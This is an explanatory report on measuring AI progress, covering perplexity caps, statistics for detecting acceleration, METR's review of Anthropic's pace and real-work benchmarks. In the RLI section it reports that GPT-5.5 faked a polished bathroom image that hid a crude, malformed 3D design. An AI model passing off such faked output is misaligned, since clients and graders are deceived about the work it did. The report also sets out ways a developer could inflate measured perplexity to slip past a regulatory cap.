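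A model can also benefit from another model's pretraining. Anthropic never released its large model Claude 3.5 Opus. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relayed a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained Opus successfully and then used it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that is right, some of Sonnet's improvement depended on pretraining that Sonnet's own loss doesn't reflect.

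When log-perplexity did fall, the gain on the index varied. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o and its log-perplexity is 0.028 lower, a gain of about 3.6 points per hundredth. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the index rose by 27 points and log-perplexity fell by 0.141, a gain of about 1.9 points per hundredth, even though post-training had presumably improved too. This is the opposite of what Pachocki expects near the floor, although two comparisons are weak evidence. METR also found no stable ratio between the two measures, according to 机器之心. OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen roughly four to ten times faster since early 2026, without a comparable change in the ECI.

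A lower log-perplexity doesn't guarantee a more useful product either. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz judges that GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence but "took steps back on many forms of usefulness", and he mostly kept using Claude Opus 5.5. That is one user's opinion, but it concerns usefulness, which log-perplexity doesn't measure.

### Ivanov's 19 open-weight models

The comparison between GPT-4o and o3 involves only a few models from one company. Vladimir Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated more generally how fast models improve when log-perplexity stays the same. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with sizes from 8 billion to a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). For each one, he measured the log-perplexity of the pretrained model it was built from. He then fitted a formula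 of this form:

ECI = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

The yearly rise in the ECI at a fixed log-perplexity, c, was 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. If two of these models predict text equally well and one is a year newer, the newer one should score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the reasoning era, so the rise at fixed log-perplexity was 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

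In this formula, log-perplexity and release date together account for 90% of the variation in the 19 ECI scores. For Pachocki's proposal, this means that a cap on log-perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave the same way. Ivanov says this is far from certain, especially because developers under a cap would put more effort into post-training.

Ivanov's estimate of 6.9 points a year could also be too low or too high for other reasons. All 19 models are reasoning models, so the estimate leaves out the gain from introducing reasoning. OpenAI gained 22 points in about eleven months between GPT-4o and o3, more than three times Ivanov's rate, with almost no change in log-perplexity. Another such discovery would make the estimate a serious underestimate. But c includes anything that improved with time, such as practice for the benchmarks behind the ECI, which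 may be more common among makers of open-weight models. Some of these developers may also have trained on the outputs of stronger closed models. If so, part of the gain depended on other companies' pretraining and would shrink if a cap applied to everyone.

### Different tokenizers and different texts

Log-perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The model gave the earlier three-token text a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.1. Suppose another model gives the same text the same probability, but its tokenizer cuts the text into two longer tokens. The second model's log-perplexity is 2.30/2, or 1.15, while the first model's is 2.30/3, or 0.77, although both predicted the text equally well. According to *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, changing the size of the vocabulary is enough to reduce perplexity.

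Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens fixes this, and Ivanov made a correction of this kind. Mowshowitz relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for GPT-4o's new tokenizer. If the new tokenizer split the code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's 0.904 would equal about 0.86 with the old one. The line from GPT-4 to GPT-4o would then look flat only because the unit had changed. This wouldn't affect the comparison between GPT-4o and o3 if they share a tokenizer, which seems likely.

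Different laboratories also measure on different texts. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 and GPT-3.5 a loss of 0.99, but these figures don't show which model was better. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Kaplan notes that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft's AI chief also considers laboratories' scores not directly comparable. Pachocki agrees that this is a problem and thinks more openness would help developers find a common method. An outsider could test every company's pretrained models on the same new text, much as Ivanov did with open-weight models, if the companies allowed it.

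Even if models were all tested on the same text, they would be scored on how well they predict what people write, whether or not it is true. Google DeepMind researchers make the related point in PYMNTS that a low score does not prove accuracy. If a text repeats a popular mistake, the model that predicts the mistake gets a lower, better score.

### Measuring on code

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Recent models train on much more code than older ones, so they would predict OpenAI's code better even if they were no better at predicting anything else.

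Pachocki partly concedes this. He says that predicting code is a poor measure of GPT-2's and GPT-3's general ability, given their training data, and that he chose the codebase because OpenAI relies on it most. Ivanov tested the objection by measuring log-perplexity separately on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all written after the models' training cutoff. The three measurements agreed closely, and the choice of text made little difference to his result.

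That is a good answer for the models he tested, but they all date from 2025 and 2026. OpenAI's series goes back to GPT-3.5, so the share of code in training probably changed much more across those models. Anthropic's curve partly supports OpenAI, because it also has a flat stretch, from mid-2024 to early 2025, followed by lower figures in 2026. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact, but notes that OpenAI admits the amount of held-out text is small.

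### How easily a developer could distort the figure

If developers had to keep perplexity above a limit, they would have a reason to make their models look worse at prediction. In an extreme example from Ivanov, a model that never outputs the letter Z assigns zero probability to every token that contains one, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A small change to GPT-6.2 Astra could make it score roughly level with GPT-4.5. If its developer altered it to give every correct token 10% less probability and spread the difference over nonsense tokens, its log-perplexity would rise by −ln 0.9, or 0.105, from 0.761 to about 0.87. The developer could undo the change before using the model.

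An inspector might notice such a crude trick. According to 机器之心, Kaplan lists subtler ones, such as changing how the learning rate (the size of each adjustment in training) falls near the end of pretraining, or leaving the test text in a format the model isn't used to. These could raise the loss without harming the model's performance after reinforcement learning. They would also cost the company almost nothing, because customers don't pay for low pretraining loss. To lower its ECI, by contrast, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results. OpenAI and Anthropic have both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. These evaluators could look for tricks that raise the loss, but they would need access to the pretrained models and the details of training.

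The figures OpenAI has published so far predate any limit, so the company had little reason to make them look worse, but its researchers had a reason to make them look better because they used these figures as their main measure of progress in pretraining. If they chose training data partly because it lowered log-perplexity on the company's code, recent models would look better on that code than on other text.

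## Detecting a change in the pace of progress

OpenAI's newer models are better than its older ones on both log-perplexity and the ECI, so both measures show growth. Whether that growth has recently accelerated, meaning that its rate has risen, depends on which of the two measures is used. If the best score rises by 15 points every year, there is growth but no acceleration. If it rises by 15 points one year and 25 the next, progress on that scale has accelerated.

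Acceleration is harder to measure than growth because it is a difference between two differences. Suppose the best model scores 135 in January, 142 in July and 151 the following January. The half-yearly gain rises from 7 points to 9, which looks like a slight acceleration. But if testing error made the July score 2 points too low, the true gains were 9 and then 7, so progress slowed down, even though growth over the year is still 16 points.

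### A trend with one break

Analysts usually look for acceleration by fitting two trends to the same scores and asking which describes them better. One is a straight line, a + bt, where t is time in years and b is the yearly gain. The other is a line that bends once:

score = a + bt + c × max(0, t − τ)

The score rises by b points a year before the date τ (the break) and by b + c points a year afterwards. If b is 15 and c is 7.5, progress has accelerated by a factor of 22.5/15, or 1.5. A program finds the values of a, b and c that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the line and the scores. It repeats this for many possible break dates and keeps the date that gives the smallest sum.

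The bent line always fits at least as well as the straight one, because setting c to zero gives the straight line back. Analysts therefore charge it for the extra freedom. A common way to do so is the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln n

Here n is the number of models, S is the sum of the squared gaps, and k is the number of fitted quantities. The trend with the lower BIC is preferred. The break adds two quantities, c and τ, so with 24 models it has to reduce S by at least 23% to lower the BIC. With six models it has to reduce S by 45%, which a curve with four adjustable quantities can easily do by chance.

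The choice of break date can greatly change the estimated acceleration. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it calculated the acceleration on its own index for several break dates. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the rate rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, but this larger factor depends on little more than the gap between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, which were released only two months apart.

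A bent line can also make a single jump look like a faster rate. Suppose the index rises by a steady 15 points a year, apart from one breakthrough that lifts every later model by 6 points. If the analyst puts the break six months before the jump and has data until six months after the jump, the fitted rate after the break is about 22 points a year. That looks like a 1.45-fold acceleration, but the index will rise by only 15 points over the next year.

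### How much six months can show

The precision of a fitted rate depends mostly on how far apart in time the models are. If scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of s, the standard error of the yearly rate is

SE = s/√((t₁ − m)² + (t₂ − m)² + … + (tₙ − m)²)

where t₁ to tₙ are the release dates in years and m is their average. Take a scatter of 2 index points and six record-setting models spaced evenly over six months. Their dates are 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 years on either side of the middle, so the squares add up to 0.175, and the standard error is 2/√0.175, or 4.8 points a year.

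Now suppose the old trend was 15 points a year, which an analyst knows precisely from earlier data, and the models of the new period appear to be improving 1.5 times as fast:

| Record-setting models | Period | Standard error of the yearly rate | 95% interval around a measured 22.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 months | 4.8 | 13 to 32 |
| 12 | 1 year | 1.8 | 19 to 26 |
| 24 | 2 years | 0.7 | 21 to 24 |

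After six months, the interval still includes the old rate of 15, and the analyst would detect a 1.5-fold increase in pace only about a third of the time. After two years, the change is eleven times the standard error, so the analyst would almost certainly detect it.

Waiting longer reduces the standard error more than testing extra models does. Twenty-four models over six months would give a standard error of 2.7, while six models over two years would give 1.2. Larger accelerations also take less time to detect. Seven models over one year would give a standard error of 2.3, which is small enough to easily detect a doubling from 15 to 30 points a year.

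#### Errors that models share

The formula assumes that each model's distance from the trend is independent of the others', but it isn't. Successive models from one company share data and training methods, so if one is above the trend, the next probably is too. The index also compares neighbouring models through many of the same benchmarks. Finally, a record series keeps only the best score so far, so a lucky score stays until another model beats it. This hides modest improvements and makes the next visible step look late and large.

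If the errors of neighbouring models have a correlation of 0.5, which fades for models further apart, the standard error rises from 4.8 to 5.6 over six months and from 0.7 to 1.1 over two years. The two-year result easily holds with this larger error. It would not hold if the error changed with time, for example if every recent model had a more generous harness, because adding more models would not average that error out.

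People also tend to look for an acceleration whenever a surprising model comes out. If someone runs a test with a 5% false alarm rate on new data each quarter for two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 34%.

### Epoch AI's search for an acceleration

The most thorough public test is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026). It uses four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and another built from WeirdML.

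Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve instead of a single bent line, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which rises to infinity at a finite date. It then tested how well each one forecast scores it had not been fitted to. It fitted the curves to the scores of models released up to some date, predicted the scores for the following six months, added one more model and repeated the process. This test guards against false breaks better than a good fit to old data does, because a curve that bends to follow noise will usually forecast badly.

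Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, compared with a straight line from 2023 onwards. Across those three, separate straight lines for models that reason at length and models that don't gave the best forecasts. The reasoning models start with a one-off jump and then improve about two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI places the change around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 but gives no exact date. Within the same few months, developers began to use more computing power for each answer and more reinforcement learning, so the scores can't show which change mattered more.

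The result held up whether Epoch AI counted only record-setting models or all the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Epoch AI also converted the records to daily values in two ways, one of which stops a burst of releases from looking like faster progress, and dropped single models or short stretches of data to see whether a different curve would then fit best. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well as the two lines, so the evidence for some acceleration is much stronger than the evidence for any particular rate.

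WeirdML was the exception, and a single straight line fit its scores best. The test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests developers have not targeted in their recent reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so it might have missed a real break. The three measures that did accelerate are mostly about programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers can train models on the results. Epoch AI concedes that the acceleration may therefore be less general than its headline suggests. For the same reason, the three measures are not independent evidence of a general acceleration.

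### The records of late 2026

Since then, the question has been whether progress has sped up again. Bogaart and colleagues write that Claude Fable 5.2's ECI of 174 is above the trend for reasoning models before Astra. They note that AI's contributions to AI research could be speeding up progress, but call the score "just one data point".

A rough calculation supports their caution. Epoch AI lists eight records from GPT-5 in August 2025 (150.0) to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 (162.5), in an edition with slightly higher scores than those quoted that June. A straight line fitted to these records rises 16.7 points a year (standard error 1.3) and reaches about 170 on the day Fable 5.2 came out. Given the scatter around the line, a new record on that date should fall between 166 and 173 about 95% of the time. Fable 5.2 scored just above that range, but its score comes from a later edition, in which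 Astra gained 2 points. If the other recent scores rose as much, Fable 5.2 would fall within the range.

The world's best score can also start rising faster without any company speeding up. Suppose one company's models start at 150 and gain 13 points every year, while a rival's start at 144 and gain 19. Both reach 163 after a year, and the rival then takes the lead, so the record rises by 13 points in the first year and 19 in the second. Something similar may have happened in 2026, when Anthropic took the lead in June after OpenAI or Google DeepMind had held every record from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 Pro.

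The same effect is visible in the companies' revenue. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in 2026 up to the time he wrote. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. Combined growth sped up largely because Anthropic's share of the total increased.

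### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Following one company avoids the problem of the lead passing between companies, and it is more informative if an outsider can see the company's unreleased models. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the result on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

#### Access and redactions

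Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and saw internal benchmark scores, training compute by area, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and Anthropic's own estimates of how much AI was speeding up its work. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free access to its models, which METR used mostly for data analysis.

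In return, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR writes that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR says that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

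METR disclosed two other problems. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

#### The rate since October 2025

METR's main conclusion is that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff on the project held this view, which implies that some disagreed.

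The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the ECI, which METR calls the AECI. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, says it is fitted to about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, combined with Epoch AI's public data. Few results connect the internal and public sets, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores. Anthropic tests for acceleration by fitting the kind of bent line described above to AECI scores.

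On the AECI, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty within one way of doing the analysis. When METR tried other reasonable choices, its estimates ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. The analyst's choices therefore matter at least as much as chance variation in the scores.

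#### The unreleased models

Part of the estimate comes from models that the public cannot use. Anthropic gave METR scores for three recent ones, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Anthropic's own report on its model Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased Anthropic models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

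The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small, but the extra models help to answer the objection that a single jump can look like a faster rate. Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the old trend in April. Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that with public models alone one could still argue for a one-time step at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise. He thinks the internal models rule that out, since they continue to pull away from the old line. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

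Including unreleased models requires care with dates. A company may release a model weeks or months after finishing it. If an analyst dated older models by release and newer ones by the end of training, a two-month gap between those dates would put the newer models 2.5 points higher relative to a trend of 15 points a year.

#### The smaller figure for all developers

When METR included models from every developer, the estimated acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

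If the early figures make Anthropic's progress before October 2025 look slower than it was, 1.9 overstates the acceleration and 1.4 is probably closer. But if other developers tuned their models more heavily, their scores are a worse guide to real ability, and including them could hide an acceleration that is clearer in Anthropic's models.

Two simpler causes may also contribute. METR's assessment covered only Anthropic, so METR presumably had no comparable scores for other companies' unreleased models. Anthropic was also catching up with the leaders for part of this period, which required it to improve faster than they did.

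On the public ECI, the record score rose by about 14.6 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by about 19 points a year from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2, so the pace increased by a factor of 1.3. That is close to the smaller figure of 1.4, and it makes 1.4 seem more believable than 1.9 for AI progress as a whole, although the comparison uses only three models and more than one edition of the index.

#### How much of it is due to AI

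METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, though other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and does not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own.

In informal Slack polls, staff who used the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, and they are compatible with a much smaller overall effect. For example, if a project's time is split equally between programming and waiting for experiments to run, and AI makes only the programming 12 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

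METR saw no bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times. It also lists reasons its estimate of the acceleration could be too high. The AECI concentrates on tasks that are easy to check, and Anthropic may have progressed unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025. A slower baseline would raise the ratio even if the present rate were the same. For example, 28 points a year is 1.9 times a baseline of 15 but only 1.4 times a baseline of 20.

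#### Responses

Much of the criticism concerns Anthropic's earlier public statements. In its August risk report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher but was more likely lower. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning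 threshold.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on the day of publication. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement. He said that many of METR's conclusions match his own and accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster. He also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's analysis of its pace.

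His argument is reasonable for training methods but less convincing for summary measures. Anthropic also had a financial interest in how the story looked, since it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. It isn't obvious whether that interest favored showing faster or slower progress, because rapid progress attracts investors but can also attract regulators.

Mowshowitz found the result unsurprising and was more struck by how many people were surprised, including METR's own team, which had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team's surprise counts slightly in METR's favour, because people who change their minds are less likely to have found only what they were looking for, but it does not replace the missing evidence. Outsiders can take 1.9 as a careful estimate of the acceleration on Anthropic's index, but they have little besides METR's word for the claim that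 AI caused most of it.

### Whether "faster" depends on the scale

All these factors assume that a point represents the same increase in capability anywhere on the index. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that nobody has shown this. Measuring a rate requires a scale with equal intervals, such as Celsius, where going from 1°C to 2°C is the same amount of warming as going from 2°C to 3°C. The ECI ranks models, but its formula determines the spacing between them. A version of the essay titled *General capability* compares this to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

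The practical result is that one series of models can be speeding up, holding steady and slowing down at once. Suppose the index rises by 15 points a year while the time horizon grows tenfold, and the models also take a test with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1:

| Year | Index | Time horizon | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 1 hour | 50% |
| 1 | 165 | 10 hours | 82% |
| 2 | 180 | 100 hours | 95% |
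| Gain in first year | 15 | 9 hours | 32 points |
| Gain in second year | 15 | 90 hours | 13 points |

Real data look much like the first two columns of results. Ho and colleagues found that the logarithm of the time horizon rises roughly in a straight line with their capability estimate, which accounts for 85% of the variation between models. On their original scale, the best models improved by 0.55 a year, with an interval from 0.45 to 0.67. By their formula, that steady improvement corresponds to a time horizon that grows 7.6-fold a year, doubling about every four months. The same progress therefore accelerates explosively when measured in hours but follows a straight line on the ECI, and both descriptions are correct.

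Most analysts avoid part of this by taking the logarithm of the horizon, so that steady doubling counts as a steady pace. Progress has accelerated on that scale too. *METR Time Horizons* estimates that the horizon grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. It predicted slower growth later in 2026 or in 2027, once reinforcement learning used a sizeable share of developers' computing power. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still about tenfold a year. So the slowdown had not arrived by then, though a trend fitted across a longer period could hide a recent speed-up or slowdown.

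A sceptic can go further, because any smooth acceleration becomes a straight line if one stretches the lower part of the scale and compresses the upper part. METR's factor of 1.9 would disappear if an index point above Anthropic's level of October 2025 represented about half as much capability as a point below it. Agreement between measures doesn't settle the matter either. *General capability* suggests that the 2024 acceleration could appear in both the ECI and time horizons because of a shared flaw, the use of tests chosen to suit the models of the day.

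Stretching a scale smoothly cannot remove a sudden change in pace. If the pace doubles on a particular day, the stretching multiplies the rates just before and just after that day by almost the same factor, so their ratio stays at about two. The claim that something abrupt happened when reasoning models arrived in 2024 therefore doesn't depend on the ECI having equal intervals. The claim that reasoning models have improved two to three times as fast since then depends on it more, because those models cover a different and much higher part of the scale.

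This reply works only for scores close to the break, where there are few models and the rates are least certain. With six records in the half-year on each side, a scatter of 2 points gives the change in rate a standard error of 6.8 points a year. A doubling from 15 to 30 points a year would be just large enough to detect, but a rise to 22.5 would be too small. The reply also doesn't answer the sceptic's point about shared flaws. If testers adopted new benchmarks or more generous harnesses when the models changed, the break would be just as sudden and would remain after any change of scale. Epoch AI's study shows no break on WeirdML, the only one of its measures whose conditions developers had apparently not trained for.

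## Whether test gains carry over to real work

The measures that accelerated in 2024 rely mostly on tasks that a program can grade, and METR limited its finding about Anthropic to well-specified tasks. This is the basis of the critics' strongest empirical point, that scores may rise sharply while most useful work, which is harder to specify and grade, hardly changes.

Enthusiasts reply that the economy takes a long time to reflect what a technology can do. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study of professional tasks, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) note that electricity, aeroplanes and computers took years or decades to spread because rules, habits and procedures had to change first. If AI follows the same pattern, productivity figures from 2026 are a poor guide to what that year's models can do.

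Both explanations may be right. Tests made from paid work help separate them, because researchers can run these tests on a model whether or not any company has adopted it.

### Office tasks and freelance projects

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as preparing a price quote from a spreadsheet, and a typical task takes an expert seven hours. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. A model succeeds if the grader prefers its work or calls it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score in the 2025 study, 47.6%. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks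 tell us?*

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) is a harder test. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects, such as animations, floor plans and product designs, most of them from freelancers on Upwork. The projects had taken people an average of 29 hours. Human graders compare the AI's files with the originals and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good.

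| RLI result | Best model | Projects completed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best agent at launch | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The last figure is from the 10 November ranking, as reported in *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026) on the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen. Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra were next, at about 21% each.

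Better models account for only part of the rise from 2.5%. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that by July agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models.

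The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 is better evidence, because both models were tested after these changes. Fable 5.2 completed about 99 projects and Fable 5 completed 38. That difference is more than six standard errors, so it can't be due to luck, though a larger budget could explain part of it.

The 26-point rise on GDPval is also too large to be chance. However, OpenAI published the prompts and files for the 220 tasks, so developers could have used them to prepare their models. Prompting also affects scores, since telling GPT-5 to check its work more carefully raised its score by about five points.

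#### Human graders and an AI judge

RLI's human graders agreed with one another more than 94% of the time at launch. High agreement was easy to reach because nearly every project failed. Two graders who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree 94% of the time. Agreement would be much more informative at a success rate of 41%.

An AI judge overstated the improvement between models. The Center for AI Safety adjusted the judge until it gave a group of older models about the same average score as people did, 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while people gave it 6.3%. Relying on the judge would have meant reporting a fivefold improvement instead of a twofold one. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a polished picture of a bathroom, but opening the actual 3D file would have shown that its design was crude and malformed. The judge still ranked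 the models in nearly the right order, so it is more useful for ranking models than for measuring the gaps between them.

#### What these scores contradict

The RLI results are strong evidence against the claim that models improve only where a program can grade them. No program can reliably decide whether a client would accept an animation, yet scores rose sharply. The work is still well specified, though, because the freelancers supplied a brief and every file needed, and Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that required talking to the client. GDPval also gives the model all the context at the start, and reports that scores fell when the model was given less.

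Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that people delegate more tasks to AI, not that AI replaces whole professions. A score of 41% on RLI also doesn't mean that AI can do 41% of all remote work, because RLI favours projects with visual results. Welingelichte Kringen reports that models still struggle when many files have to fit together, as in a 3D model of a house. Programming projects also often go wrong, which is surprising given the models' scores on programming benchmarks.

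RLI also gives little support for applying time horizons to work other than software. Models were no less likely to complete projects that had taken people longer. They can produce some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still cannot transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly.

### Developers working with and without AI

A model that passes such tests may still not help the people who use it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, run for METR, with 16 programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks on mature projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed the cut had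 been 20%.

Random assignment makes the trial good evidence of how AI tools affected those developers between February and June 2025. Measuring the effect of better models would require repeating the trial later.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result alone rules out zero effect.

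The change between the trials is a little clearer. Tasks took 1.19 times as long with AI as without it in the first trial and 0.82 times as long in the second, a fall of 31%. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, the 95% interval for that fall runs from about 5% to 50%. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the fall, but other differences between the trials might. For the second trial, METR cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, and 30% to 50% of developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks on which AI was forbidden. METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit of AI because the missing tasks are those where AI helps most. It calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

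The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the models, because the tools around them improved and developers learned to use them. Giving one group of developers an old model and another group a new one, in the same software, would separate the models' effect from the other two.

Asking people how much AI helps them is easier but less reliable. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. The original trial was under way in March 2025, and its developers believed AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down. The survey covered different people and different work, so the trial doesn't refute it, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

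### From code to finished software

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing website GitHub. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who never adopted it and had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

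They estimated the combined effect of three kinds of tool: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The table gives activity as a multiple of what they would expect without the tools:

| Stage of the work | Activity with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
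| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Slow adoption can't explain this difference, because all these developers had already adopted the tools.

Developers might adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period, which would make the tool look more useful than it is. Demirer and colleagues checked for this with two products that don't use AI. One had no lasting effect on commits and the other raised them by 23%, far below the 109% for agents that work alongside a developer. So busy periods probably explain only a small part of the 109% increase.

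The best evidence that better models caused some of the increase comes from the earliest users of Claude Code. The tool's effect on their commits levelled off while Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were Anthropic's best models, then rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Practice with the tool should have produced a more gradual rise. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change, showed no such rise. But the Claude Code data end only weeks after Opus 4.5 appeared, and Anthropic may have improved the software around the model at the same time.

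The 30% figure for releases is less certain. Among the agents that work alongside developers, Claude Code raised releases by 29%, while the other two had almost no measurable effect. Because Demirer and colleagues measured each person's percentage change, they also had to leave out anyone who had made no releases in the weeks before adoption. The figure therefore excludes people who shipped their first program with AI's help, and may miss an important benefit.

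App store data suggest that some of those people exist. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months did not increase, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025.

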